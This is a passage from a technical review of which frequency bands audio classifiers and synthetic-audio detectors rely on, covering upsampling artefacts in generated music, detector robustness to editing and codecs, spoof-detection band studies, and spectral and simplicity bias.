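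The filters for scenes were concentrated at lower frequencies than those for music or speech, and more of the music filters than the speech filters responded to low frequencies. Lee and colleagues think the scene result probably reflects the data, which consisted of 17 kinds of simple traffic and warning sounds. The result therefore applies more to these sounds than to scenes in general. The network also did not classify them very well, with an F-score of 38.9%.

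*Towards Universal End-to-End Affect Recognition from Multilingual Speech by ConvNets* (2019) describes a similar pattern for emotion recognition. One group of first-layer filters peaked between 0 and 250 Hz, which fits the importance of pitch. The paper suggests that high-frequency filters were lacking because high frequencies may not be useful for recognizing emotion, or because there may have been too little training data to learn such filters. Inspecting the filters alone can't show which explanation is right.

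Filters may also reflect the design of the network and the general statistics of sound. In *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* (2022), the centres of narrow filters moved towards mel spacing regardless of where they started. The network also learned wide filters that were important for its accuracy but are poorly described by a single centre frequency.

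A filter's frequency shows what the filter responds to, but the classifier's decision depends on how later layers use that response. Suppose 50 low-frequency filters each add 0.01 to the score for "siren" and one high-frequency filter adds 2. Removing all 50 low-frequency filters lowers the score by only 0.5, even though counting filters suggests that the network relies on low frequencies. Later layers might also ignore the low-frequency filters or use them only to estimate loudness. The artificial sound that excites a filter most may never occur in a real recording.

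### How far the results compare

The table brings together the tests with usable scores or clear class differences.

| Task and source | Model and data | Test | Result with full input | Result with limited or altered spectrum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion (Van Gisteren) | wav2vec 2.0, IEMOCAP | Keep 300–3,400 Hz, no retraining | 92.85% accuracy | 74.45% accuracy, with sadness the least stable emotion |
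| Speech recognition (*Dompteur*) | Kaldi recogniser | Remove inaudible sound and retrain | 5.90% word error rate | 6.50% word error rate |
| Speech recognition (Shah and colleagues) | Whisper large and base, English speech | Filters, resampling and amplification combined | 8.0% and 9.6% word error rate | Adjusted increases of 12.7 and 88.8 |
| Scenes (Phaye and colleagues) | Convolutional networks, DCASE 2018 | Train on low, middle and high parts | 72.18% accuracy with all parts | Low part best for airports, middle relatively good for buses |
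| Sound events (*Offload Rethinking*) | ESC-10 and UrbanSound8K | Classify from high or low bands only | Not part of this comparison | High bands better for helicopters, waves and drilling |

These rows can't be used to rank tasks by how much of the spectrum they need, because the scores measure different things, only some models had a chance to adapt to the missing bands, and each study uses a different upper cutoff for "low" frequencies.

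Even under a shared definition of severity, two filters with the same severity can keep bands of different widths. *MRMAD* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether audio-language models notice degraded sound, uses a band-pass filter whose width is a fixed fraction of its centre frequency. With a fraction of 0.5, it keeps 750–1,250 Hz around a centre of 1 kHz but 3–5 kHz around a centre of 4 kHz. The benchmark also uses wider bands for sound events than for speech and music at the same nominal severity, because narrow bands made the results harder to interpret.

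The evidence on emotion is limited, since the results for separate emotions come from one classifier in a bachelor's thesis. None of the tests in the table covers speaker recognition. The closest result is the AudioMNIST experiment on speakers' sex, which changed the spacing of harmonics instead of removing bands. ESC-50 includes animal sounds, but Dettmer and colleagues' curves don't separate them from the other classes, so they can't show which band a classifier of birds or dogs depends on.

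## Where in the spectrum do detectors of synthetic audio find their evidence?

A detector of synthetic audio can legitimately use traces of how a file was made, even inaudible ones, but a new generator may not leave the same traces.

Where detectors find evidence in the spectrum depends on the generator and the detector. Researchers have found it below 400 Hz, where the pitch of the voice lies, and in the last 800 Hz below the Nyquist limit. In generated music, they have found it in narrow peaks at regular intervals.

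### What generators do to the spectrum

Speech generators commonly predict a coarse spectrogram, then use a vocoder to turn it into a waveform. Gao, Vuong and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Spoofing Detection Inspired from Audio Generation Artifacts*, point out that these systems usually build sound in short blocks, with nothing to keep consecutive blocks consistent. Training typically minimises the squared error in each cell of a mel spectrogram, which favours averages. If a cell is equally likely to be 0 or 10 in real speech, predicting 5 gives the lowest expected error, even though real speech never has that value there.

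Gao and colleagues expect artefacts especially at high frequencies. One plausible reason is that the mel scale has so few bands at the top of the spectrum that the vocoder must fill in most of the detail there.

Generated audio can also lack energy above the generator's Nyquist limit. *MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark of 361,166 tracks for testing detectors of generated music, includes human compositions remixed by a version of the generator MusicGen. The remixes were generated at 32 kHz and then converted to 48 kHz, which should leave almost nothing above 16 kHz. A detector could use that gap, but it might then flag any real recording stored at 32 kHz.

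Real and fake speech also differ in pitch, at the low end of the spectrum. Xue, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Audio Deepfake Detection Based on a Combination of F0 Information*, compared the fundamental frequencies of 7,355 real and 7,355 fake utterances from ASVspoof 2019. The distribution for real speech had distinct peaks, while the one for fake speech was smoother. Most values in both were below 400 Hz.

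### Why upsampling produces regular peaks

Many music generators produce a compressed code, then expand it into a waveform with a decoder network. The decoder starts with a few values per second and multiplies their number in several steps. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), from researchers at the streaming company Deezer, derives the spectral traces these steps leave.

Suppose one layer outputs f_s values per second and the next layer needs k times as many. A transposed convolution, the usual tool, is equivalent to inserting k − 1 zeros after each value and then applying a short filter. If s is the original sequence, the sequence with zeros is

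v(n) = s(n/k) if k divides n, and 0 otherwise

The zeros add nothing to the Fourier sum, so only the terms with n = km remain:

V(f) = Σ v(n) · e^(−2πifn/(k·f_s)) = Σ s(m) · e^(−2πifm/f_s) = S(f)

The two spectra are identical, but S(f) repeats every f_s, because adding f_s to f multiplies each term by e^(−2πim), which is 1. In the original layer, the repeats lay above the Nyquist limit of f_s/2. The new limit is k·f_s/2, so the range contains several copies of the old spectrum.

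Hidden layers usually have a large constant component, because networks add a constant (the bias) to a layer's output and a common activation function replaces every negative value with zero, which raises the average. A constant is a peak at 0 Hz, and the copies add peaks at f_s, 2f_s and so on, up to the new limit, giving ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks in total, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

For example, if a layer outputs the constant sequence 1, 1, 1, ... at 1,000 values per second and k = 4, inserting three zeros after each value gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... at 4,000 values per second. The result pulses 1,000 times a second, so its spectrum has peaks at 0, 1,000 and 2,000 Hz.

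The filter that follows could in principle remove the peaks, since four equal weights would turn the pulses back into a constant. But a filter with three, five or seven weights has a smooth frequency response, and training is unlikely to give it zeros at exactly the frequencies of the peaks.

When a decoder stacks several such layers, each one copies the peaks of the layers before it. Encodec, a widely used neural codec (a pair of networks that compress audio and reconstruct it), has steps of 8, 5, 4 and 2. Their product is 320, so the theory predicts 161 peaks. At Encodec's 48 kHz setting, these peaks fall every 150 Hz from 0 to 24 kHz.

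The positions of the peaks depend only on the step sizes and the sampling rate, not on what the network learned. To test this, the Deezer team trained the codec DAC four times, twice on the same music with different random seeds and once on each of two other collections. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies each time, with slightly different heights. This supports the theory beyond its mathematical derivation, which doesn't cover every component of a real decoder.

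Some generators interpolate between values instead of inserting zeros. *A Fourier Explanation* argues that its result also holds for linear interpolation, but this claim seems too strong, because interpolating between equal values gives the same value, so a constant component produces no pulses or peaks. Only content slightly above 0 Hz would leave weak copies.

### How well the peaks identify generated music

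The same paper describes a simple detector based on these peaks. It averages a track's spectrum over time, which smooths out the melody, then subtracts a baseline so that only narrow peaks remain. A logistic regression with one weight per frequency classifies the result. The detector uses only 5 to 16 kHz, to exclude most of the melody and the region that MP3 compression removes.

The detector correctly labelled 99.87% of real tracks and at least 99.68% of the tracks reconstructed by each of three decoders. These figures are convincing because both classes contained the same music, a design that Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) had introduced in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* to avoid shortcuts. If the generated songs were mostly pop and the real ones mostly classical, a detector might learn to recognise genre instead. Compression can also mislead a detector.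 The generator Riffusion, for instance, exports all its songs as MP3 files at 192 kbps. Afchar and colleagues therefore passed real songs through each decoder and saved the output at the original bitrate.

The peak detector's scores on songs from the commercial generators Suno and Udio warrant more caution because these songs have no real counterparts. The Deezer team compared them with unrelated real tracks, which may differ from the generated songs in ways other than being real. The detector used the 1 to 8 kHz band of audio resampled to 16 kHz.

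| Generator version | In the training data? | Share detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100.00% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100.00% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.90% |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100.00% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.83% |

The results for Suno are what we'd expect if its versions share step sizes. The Deezer team suspect that Udio changed its architecture between versions, which would explain the failure on Udio 32, but they can't check because both systems are closed. Their detector's learned weights also showed a clear pattern of peaks for Suno but were harder to interpret for Udio. SpecTTTra, a network with about 20 million parameters compared with the detector's 10,000, detected 96% of Udio 32 in an earlier test with different real music, so it presumably used some other trace.

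The network that Afchar and colleagues trained on whole spectrograms had similar limits. It was 99.8% accurate on music from decoders in its training data, but versions trained on one decoder family detected almost none of the music from another. Different quality settings of the same decoder had little effect on detection.

*MUSEBENCH* lists recurring signs of generated music, including upsampling peaks, odd chord progressions, and notes that a human performer couldn't physically play. A detector that recognised the last two would not depend on any particular band.

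### What editing and compression do to these detectors

Afchar and colleagues also tested the network, without retraining it, on clips altered in ways that any user could reproduce. The table shows the percentage of each class that the network labelled correctly. Ranges cover different quality settings of the same decoder. GriffinMel converts audio to a mel spectrogram and back with a standard algorithm, and Musika is a music generator.

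| Change to the clips | Encodec | DAC | GriffinMel | Musika | Real music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7–100 | 99.3–99.7 | 99.8–100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Equalisation | 95.1–97.4 | 91.7–93.9 | 96.6–98.0 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Time stretch, up to 20% | 72.5–76.4 | 79.1–84.4 | 72.2–83.4 | 76.5 | 99.4 |
| Pitch shift, up to 2 semitones | 1.1–1.2 | 1.7–3.1 | 97.5–99.3 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
| White noise | 23.0–34.9 | 50.3–58.0 | 11.9–19.5 | 16.9 | 99.9 |
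| MP3, 64 kbps | 7.0–57.0 | 44.3–69.7 | 41.3–92.4 | 49.4 | 99.3 |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 0.8–12.7 | 2.9–7.5 | 26.7–56.9 | 40.7 | 99.7 |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 8.9–15.3 | 8.3–8.8 | 55.0–90.1 | 63.4 | 99.5 |

Accuracy on real music stayed above 99% throughout, while several scores for fake music fell almost to zero. Afchar and colleagues infer that the network detects known traces and classifies music as real when it finds none. Average accuracy hides this failure. On pitch-shifted clips it is 66.6%, though the network misses nearly everything from Encodec and DAC.

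They were unsure why the network coped with equalisation and, to some extent, with time stretching. The later Fourier analysis suggests an explanation, at least for Encodec and DAC. Equalisation changes the loudness of broad regions but doesn't move narrow peaks, and time stretching blurs the peaks without moving them. A pitch shift of two semitones, however, moves a peak at 8 kHz by nearly 1 kHz. GriffinMel and Musika both produce a spectrogram before the waveform, so their traces may not be peaks at fixed frequencies, which would explain why pitch shifts hardly affect the detection of their output.

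Changing the speed of a track has the same effect. Dugelay and colleagues reimplemented the peak detector and tested it on songs from Suno v5 played at between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal speed. Its F1-score fell from 0.998 to 0.008 because almost no fakes reached the threshold. The scores still partly separated fakes from real tracks, as the probability that a random fake scored higher than a random real track fell only from 1.000 to 0.745. Dugelay and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using a logarithmic frequency axis, on which a speed change shifts every part of the pattern by the same distance. Their version still needs retraining for each new generator.

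*The AI music arms race* (2025) studied detectors on 30,000 full tracks, 20,000 of them generated. Dugelay and colleagues report that resampling the audio to 22.05 kHz, which removes everything above about 11 kHz, alone changed the label of many generated tracks, even with a commercial detector. The detectors in that study used cues from below 500 Hz to above 10 kHz.

### Mixtures of speech and background sound

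Ge and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of which frequency bands detectors rely on for speech and everyday sounds. Their training data came from the CompSpoof V2 dataset and consisted of voices mixed with background events. The 25,189 mixtures in which both parts were real were labelled "real", and just over 100,000 with at least one fake part were labelled "fake". They left out unmixed recordings so that a detector couldn't learn to recognise the mixing itself.

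All four detectors start with a pretrained encoder:

- **XLS-R** was pretrained on speech in many languages, and a simple classifier uses its output.
- **Whisper** is the encoder of a speech recogniser, with the same kind of classifier.
- **Qwen2-Audio, discriminative** passes the output of a Whisper encoder to a large language model and adds a classifier at the end.
- **Qwen2-Audio, generative** is the same model, but it answers with the word "real" or "fake".

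Each test compares the fully real mixtures with one kind of fake, using band-stop filters and no retraining. The first table covers fake events mixed with real speech. All figures are equal error rates (EERs) in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Band removed | XLS-R | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio (discriminative) | Qwen2-Audio (generative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.50 | 8.29 | 13.38 | 12.91 |
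| 0–0.8 kHz | 12.78 | 18.30 | 14.61 | 13.08 |
| 0.8–2.4 kHz | 11.39 | 25.34 | 11.31 | 11.11 |
| 2.4–4 kHz | 9.00 | 11.25 | 12.40 | 11.62 |
| 4–5.6 kHz | 10.43 | 10.26 | 11.91 | 11.33 |
| 5.6–7.2 kHz | 13.15 | 13.44 | 9.76 | 9.97 |
| 7.2–8 kHz | 26.15 | 27.23 | 19.47 | 20.71 |

The top band matters most to every detector, although it is only half as wide as each of the four middle bands. For Whisper, the middle band at 0.8–2.4 kHz matters almost as much. But both Qwen2-Audio detectors do slightly better when any one of the four middle bands is removed.

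For fake speech mixed with real events, the pattern is quite different:

| Band removed | XLS-R | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio (discriminative) | Qwen2-Audio (generative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.21 | 23.15 | 23.74 | 23.25 |
| 0–0.8 kHz | 32.53 | 26.68 | 25.82 | 25.63 |
| 0.8–2.4 kHz | 23.67 | 23.95 | 25.09 | 24.67 |
| 2.4–4 kHz | 24.81 | 26.06 | 24.08 | 23.48 |
| 4–5.6 kHz | 23.26 | 22.86 | 23.33 | 22.87 |
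| 5.6–7.2 kHz | 24.66 | 24.93 | 22.66 | 21.79 |
| 7.2–8 kHz | 22.37 | 28.43 | 21.39 | 21.32 |

XLS-R now depends mainly on the lowest band, while Whisper's performance still drops most when the top band is removed. Removing the top band lowers the equal error rate (EER) of both Qwen2-Audio detectors by about 2 points, which is small but several times the variation between training runs.

Ge and colleagues found from the generative version's scores that, without the top band, it confidently classified fewer fakes as real. They conclude that this band mainly carries cues about the event. The event is genuine in these mixtures, so a detector that judges the whole recording by its top band would wrongly classify a fake voice as real.

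### Does the encoder decide the band?

Ge and colleagues conclude that a detector's encoder, rather than the classifier behind it, determines which frequencies the detector relies on. Some of their results are consistent with this. The two Qwen2-Audio detectors produce their answers differently, but their EERs always stay within 1.6 points of each other in both of the paper's tables. When the speech is fake, removing 0–0.8 kHz raises the EER of XLS-R by 11.3 points and those of the three detectors with Whisper encoders by only 2.1 to 3.5.

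But the three detectors with Whisper encoders also differ sharply from one another. On fake events, removing 0.8–2.4 kHz raises the plain Whisper detector's error by 17 points and lowers that of both Qwen2-Audio detectors by about 2 points. On fake speech, removing the top band raises the plain Whisper detector's error and lowers that of the other two. The band that matters most for fake speech is the same for the Qwen2-Audio detectors as for XLS-R.

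So something other than the type of encoder has a large effect. It could be the language model or the way the encoders were adapted. Ge and colleagues retrained the whole Whisper detector but trained only a small set of added weights for Qwen2-Audio. Only one detector uses XLS-R, so we can't separate that encoder's effect from the effects of the detector's other features. Attaching XLS-R to the same language model would be a better test, because if the encoder determines the preferred band, the band should change with the encoder. The existing results support a weaker claim, that detectors trained on the same recordings can depend on very different bands and that the encoder is probably one reason.

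A second complication is that most of the errors on fake speech come from one generator, SoulX-Podcast, which produces podcast-style conversation. It is the only one of the test set's three sources of fake speech that does not also appear in the training data. The other two are MLAAD and ASVspoof 5.

| Source of the fake speech | XLS-R | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio (discriminative) | Qwen2-Audio (generative) |
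| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLAAD | 4.61 | 4.21 | 9.03 | 9.56 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 4.08 | 2.86 | 6.81 | 6.65 |
| SoulX-Podcast | 36.70 | 41.43 | 49.52 | 41.52 |

On the two familiar sources, fake speech is easier to detect than fake events overall. On SoulX-Podcast, one detector does no better than chance. When the event behind a SoulX-Podcast voice is also fake, the equal error rates fall to between 16% and 20%, probably because the detectors are picking up the fake event rather than the fake voice.

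This makes the band results for fake speech hard to interpret, since Ge and colleagues don't break them down by source. XLS-R's loss of 11.3 points without the lowest band could mean that it stops recognising familiar generators, that it loses its limited ability to detect SoulX-Podcast, or both. A drop on familiar generators would show which evidence the detector has learned to use, while a drop on SoulX-Podcast would reveal more about how it classifies speech it was never trained to recognise.

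### Low bands or high bands?

Researchers have long disagreed about which part of the spectrum is best for detecting fake speech. In their survey *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection*, Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang (2024) favour low frequencies. They describe features from 0–4 kHz as more robust to codecs and noise, and high bands as prone to overfitting. They also cite an equal error rate of 1.15% on ASVspoof 2019 for a detector that uses only the pitch band.

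The original figure, from Xue and colleagues, is 1.21%. They trained the same kind of network separately on different parts of the spectrogram:

| Band used for training and testing | EER |
| --- | --- |
| 0–400 Hz | 1.21% |
| Everything above 400 Hz | 11.51% |
| 0–4 kHz | 1.76% |
| 4–8 kHz | 13.27% |
| 0–8 kHz | 4.80% |

The network did better with only the pitch band, which is 45 of the spectrogram's 865 rows, than with the whole spectrogram. Overfitting is a reasonable explanation. The training set has six kinds of fake speech, and 11 of the 13 kinds in the test set are new, so high-frequency details that identify the first six may be useless for the new ones. The upper rows still contain useful evidence. When Xue and colleagues averaged the scores of the pitch-band network and the network for the rows above that band, the EER fell to 0.59%.

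Xue and colleagues plausibly attribute the success of the lowest band to unnatural pitch, but the band also contains mains hum, room noise and the effects of any low-frequency filtering, which they don't test separately. Wang and Yamagishi's band-removal experiments give the pitch explanation some indirect support. According to Xue and colleagues' summary, those experiments found the useful information between 0.1 and 2.4 kHz, above the usual mains frequencies. However, the detectors in those experiments may have relied on something other than pitch.

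Gao and colleagues found what appears to be the opposite on the same dataset. When they used a feature that measures repeating patterns across a mel spectrogram, the high-frequency section worked better than the low-frequency section, and the full range worked best. They don't report figures for this comparison or the frequency at which they split the spectrogram. If they split the mel bands into equal halves, the boundary would be at about 1.8 kHz and more than half of Xue and colleagues' "low" band would count as "high", so the two results might not conflict.

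The dataset also gives one attack, A17, a great deal of influence over a detector's overall score. A17 converts a real voice by filtering its waveform. One of Gao and colleagues' detectors had an EER of 26.5% on A17, below 0.6% on each of the other 12 attacks, and 5.1% on all 13 together, so its overall score depended almost entirely on A17. Xue and colleagues say that the pitch band still catches A17, and that high-frequency features work very well against four other attacks, including a vocoder and a method that joins pieces of recorded speech. A ranking of bands on ASVspoof 2019 may therefore largely reflect which band exposes A17.

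Tak and colleagues' classifiers detected three attacks using only the top 400 Hz, and they concluded that different methods leave traces in different bands. *Spoofing Attack Detection using the Non-linear Fusion of Sub-band Classifiers* builds on this by combining several classifiers, each tuned to the band that reveals particular attacks. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, this system has an EER of 2.92%, against 8.09% and 9.57% for two standard classifiers of the same simple type.

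### What codecs and newer datasets change

On telephone calls that carry nothing above 4 kHz, a detector can't rely on high bands. A detector that uses lower frequencies may fail too, because compression also changes the sound that remains. In the music experiments, the detector failed on audio compressed with AAC at 64 kbps, even though its pitch and speed were unchanged.

ASVspoof 2019 can't be used to test this because its recordings are clean. The 2021 edition uses speech sent through real telephone systems with various codecs and sampling rates. In the survey's results table, one detector's EER rises from 1.06% on the 2019 test set to 6.92% on the 2021 telephone set, and another's from 1.77% to 6.43%. The table also lists a detector that uses only 0–4 kHz, with an EER of 1.14% on the 2019 data, but gives no 2021 result for it, so the comparison that would best test the case for low bands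 is missing.

*Low Pass Filtering and Bandwidth Extension for Robust Anti-spoofing Countermeasure* (2022) removes the high frequencies to make detectors less sensitive to codecs, and reports a further gain when a neural network restores them. The restored band can't contain new evidence about the original recording, because the network infers it from the lower frequencies. The further gain might come from giving the detector a full spectrum like those it handles best, or from making existing evidence easier to use.

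Newer collections also contain many more generators. The 2021 deepfake set has more than 100 synthesis methods, and MLAAD had 54 speech generators in 23 languages when the survey appeared. A single attack like A17 therefore has less influence on the average, although SoulX-Podcast had a similar effect on Ge and colleagues' results for fake speech. In those results, the best band also depended on which component was fake, so it is less useful to ask whether low or high frequencies are better overall. For the XLS-R detector, the low band was best for fake speech but not for fake background events.

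Most of this debate concerns only frequencies below 8 kHz, because speech detectors usually work on audio sampled at 16 kHz. MLAAD's files are sampled at 22 kHz, so they can contain sound up to 11 kHz, but a 16 kHz detector discards everything above 8 kHz. In music, the peak detector used evidence from 5 to 16 kHz. Speech generators that use the same kind of upsampling may leave similar peaks above 8 kHz, but these tests couldn't have detected them.

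## Why does a network settle on one band rather than another?

Ge and colleagues compared detectors that were trained on the same recordings but relied on different bands, so the recordings can't be the whole explanation. A network may rely on a band because it is the best predictor of the label in the training data, or because its cue is the simplest to learn. The front end may also represent that band more finely or more strongly than others, or pretraining may already have made the network sensitive to it.

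An experiment could separate these four explanations by planting two cues. Add a faint hiss at 1–1.5 kHz and another at 6–6.5 kHz to the training clips, and make both louder in one class than in the other. After training, test the network on clips in which the two hisses point to opposite labels, so that its answers show which one it relies on. Then change one thing at a time and train again:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
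| --- | --- | --- |
| The band predicts the label best | How often each hiss agrees with the label | The network relies on the more reliable hiss, whichever band it is in |
| Its cue is simplest to learn | The rule that links each hiss to the label, with both equally reliable | The network relies on the hiss with the simpler rule |
| The front end represents it more finely or strongly | The scale or normalisation of the spectrogram | The preferred band changes although the recordings don't |
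| Pretraining already favoured it | Pretrained or random starting weights | The preference appears only with pretrained weights |

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment on audio, but several studies cover parts of it.

### Distinctive frequencies come first

The best-controlled study uses pictures. In 2023, Wang and colleagues generated four datasets of 32 × 32-pixel images and divided the range of spatial frequencies (how finely the brightness varies across the picture) into four bands. Each dataset had a different special band and the same four classes:

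| Class | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Single-band | Only the special band |
| Three-band | The other three bands |
| Patterned | The other three bands, plus a fixed pattern of eight frequencies spread over the whole spectrum |
| Full-spectrum | All four bands |

One experiment tracked the F1-score of ResNet18, a standard image network, on each class over the first 500 training steps. In every dataset, the network generally recognised the single-band class first, even when its band was the highest. This is good evidence against the idea that networks always start with low frequencies. But the band was both a highly reliable cue and an easy one to use, so the experiment can't separate the effects of predictive value and simplicity.

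Wang and colleagues also removed two of the four bands from the test images. If a network still recognised the full-spectrum class, they took this as a sign of a frequency shortcut. ResNet18's result for that class changed by only about 1 point in the datasets with the lowest and highest special bands. Wang and colleagues report the change for three other networks, in percentage points:

| Special band | Bands left in the test images | AlexNet | ResNet9 | VGG16 |
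| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Lowest and highest | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Second | Second and highest | −10.4 | −7.0 | −10.8 |
| Third | Third and highest | −24.4 | −26.4 | −21.0 |
| Highest | Lowest and highest | −3.8 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The networks therefore needed only part of the spectrum, though this was less clear for the two middle bands. It's debatable whether this is a shortcut. Each of these tests left the special band and one other band. The single-band and three-band classes each had content in only one of the two. The patterned class had content in both, but only its fixed pattern reached into the special band. So two bands could be enough to identify the full-spectrum class. The networks may have learned a rule that works for these four classes instead of the designers' definition. If so, they would mislabel a fifth class with content in just those two bands.

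To look for distinctive frequencies in real photographs, Wang and colleagues devised a measure that compares the classes before any training. For class i at spatial frequency (u, v), it is

D_i(u, v) = Σ sign(E_i(u, v) − E_j(u, v)), summed over all other classes j

E_i is the average strength of that frequency in the images of class i. With ten classes, D_i ranges from −9, if class i has less energy at that frequency than every other class, to +9, if it has more than every other class. On a ten-class set of photographs, zebras had unusually high values at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds had low values almost everywhere. Networks learned to recognise these two classes faster than most others.

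The same count would work for the rows of a spectrogram, but it does not include the size of each difference or the variation within a class. A class average that is 0.01 dB higher counts as much as one that is 20 dB higher. Wang and colleagues warn against using the measure to predict which class a network will learn first.

Changing the training data also moved the shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for zebras, ResNet18 still recognised 80% of the zebra images. It also labelled 12% of the other images "zebra". After they added training images with altered textures, the first figure fell to 6%. Siamese cats took over: with the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for cats, the network recognised 98% of the cats but also labelled 55% of the other images "Siamese cat". (Part of that could be a default answer, as in the FreqReX tests.)

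### A better predictor can lose

A network can settle on one band even when other frequencies predict the label better. Şirin and colleagues found this in images where fine texture matters, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. Their networks relied on a few of the lowest spatial frequencies, although higher ones were more predictive. Training and testing without the low frequencies improved performance by up to 10% on familiar data and by up to 40% under artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. On ordinary photographs with unfamiliar kinds of background, the gain was up to 8%.

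For ground surfaces, ResNet-50's average accuracy over six training set-ups rose from 69.0% to 76.0% when the researchers removed only the lowest component, and peaked at 76.8% when they removed four. In the cosine transform they used, the lowest component is the average level of each colour channel, so most of the gain came from removing the picture's overall brightness and colour.

Removing low-frequency components involves a trade-off when the corruption affects high frequencies. Blur hardly harms a network that relies on low frequencies, because it leaves them almost intact. Removing them leaves the network with better evidence, but blur destroys part of that evidence. Accuracy on blurred images therefore rose or fell depending on which effect was larger. Removal also lowered the accuracy of two vision transformers on fabrics. On satellite and galaxy images, it lowered accuracy by about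 1% on familiar data but raised it by 3% to 7% on corrupted data.

Şirin and colleagues attribute the reliance on low frequencies to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complex ones. A small example shows how a network can learn a simple cue first even when a complex one is equally reliable. Let y be +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and start with one weight per cue. The simple cue is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. The complex cue is 0 in class A and either +1 or −1, equally often, in class B. Both identify the class perfectly. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times the cue. This average is 1 for the simple cue and 0 for the complex cue, whose positive and negative values cancel. A network has to combine several weights before it can use the complex cue.

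The simple cue then reduces how fast the network learns the other one. With the usual training objective, each example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. If the simple cue raises p from 0.5 to 0.98, that influence falls by a factor of 25. Theorists call this kind of competition gradient starvation.

However, the image results don't prove that simplicity is the cause, because low frequencies also carry most of the energy in pictures. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rescaling all the frequency components to equal average energy before training. If the network then no longer relied on low frequencies, their greater energy would have been the cause.

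### Spectral bias is about the rule, not the pitch

In related work, *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks tend to learn "low frequency functions" first. "Frequency" here is easily confused with audio frequency, but it measures how often the network's output rises and falls as the input changes.

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the standard demonstration. A network with one input and one output learns to match a curve y(x) by minimising the average squared error:

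L = (1/N) · Σ |f(x_i) − y_i|²

At intervals during training, the experimenter takes the Fourier transform of the remaining error, f(x) − y(x). The slowly varying components of the error vanish much sooner than the rapidly varying ones, some of which may persist after the loss has levelled off. Activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU, weaken this effect.

For an audio classifier, x could be the level of sound between 7.2 and 8 kHz, and f(x) the score for "fake". The rule "fake if this band is quiet" changes the score once as the level rises, so it is a low-frequency function even though it depends on the highest-pitched sounds in the recording. A rule that outputs "fake" when the level at 100 Hz is 30–31, 33–34 or 36–37 dB is a high-frequency function of a low-pitched sound. Spectral bias favours a rule with one threshold over a rule with several, in any band. It is therefore a version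 of the simplicity explanation and gives no reason to expect networks to prefer bass.

*Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) makes the same distinction for images. The input frequencies a network learns first depend on the dataset, but they are often the low ones because these dominate the statistics of natural images. The two kinds of frequency aren't fully independent, though. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured spectral bias in image classifiers and found that it is sensitive to the low frequencies common in natural images.

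### What carries over from pictures to sound

The competition between cues should carry over from image classifiers to audio classifiers, because both usually learn with the same kind of objective and the same gradient-based methods. Audio networks may also learn a distinctive band first, whether it is high or low. This tendency may even be stronger in audio, because an acoustic band sits in fixed rows of the spectrogram, where a network can find it easily, while a spatial frequency is spread over the whole picture.

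Image networks' preference for low spatial frequencies doesn't imply that audio networks prefer low-pitched sound. If a network treats a log spectrogram as an image, the lowest spatial component is the clip's average level, and the next ones describe slow fades and a gradual tilt from bass to treble. A microphone that dulls the treble produces such a tilt. A steady mains hum produces a thin horizontal line, which is fine detail along the frequency axis. The image results therefore suggest that networks would pick up loudness and microphone colouring more readily than hum, but these studies didn't test that. The gains of 10% and 40% also don't show how much an audio classifier would improve without its lowest band.

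### How the front end favours a band

The scale of the input can determine which of two equally informative bands a network relies on. Suppose one row of a spectrogram is 10 dB above average in class A and 10 dB below it in class B, while another row differs by only 1 dB each way. Both rows separate the classes perfectly. In a linear classifier that starts with zero weights, a training step changes each weight in proportion to its input x, and the weight is then multiplied by x again, so each row adds to the score in proportion to x². The 10 dB row therefore supplies 100/101 of the score. With Adam, a common training method that rescales the step for each weight, it would supply 10/11 after the first step.

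Per-band normalisation removes this advantage by subtracting each row's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each row then supplies half the score. But normalisation also makes a row that contains only faint recorder noise as prominent as one full of speech, which could lead the network to learn a shortcut in an almost empty band.

Taking logarithms can also turn a faint difference between recordings into a large difference in the network's input. Many front ends add a small floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰, so that silence doesn't produce minus infinity. A band with a faint hiss of energy 10⁻⁶ then has a level of −60 dB. If a codec empties the band, its level drops to about −100 dB. The network receives this 40 dB gap in every column of the spectrogram, though people may hear no difference.

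Mel scaling gives low bands more rows. The earlier 64-band example has 19 below 0.8 kHz and only 2 above 7.2 kHz. If every row carried the same class difference, the low band would start with a 19-to-2 advantage in the linear classifier. But this advantage is easy to overcome. Whisper's encoder takes a mel spectrogram, yet Ge and colleagues' Whisper detector depended heavily on 7.2–8 kHz when the background sound was fake.

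The clearest audio evidence for the front-end explanation comes from GTZAN, where classifiers using scattering features lost much of their recall when infrasound was removed, while those using other features lost almost none. The music and the learning methods were the same, so the features made the difference. Input resolution had an effect in images too. When Şirin and colleagues reduced pictures of ground surfaces from 224 to 56 pixels a side, the lowest-frequency component's share of the accuracy rose from 28% to 47%. This suggests checking whether an audio classifier's band reliance changes with the resolution of its spectrogram.

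### How pretraining changes the choice

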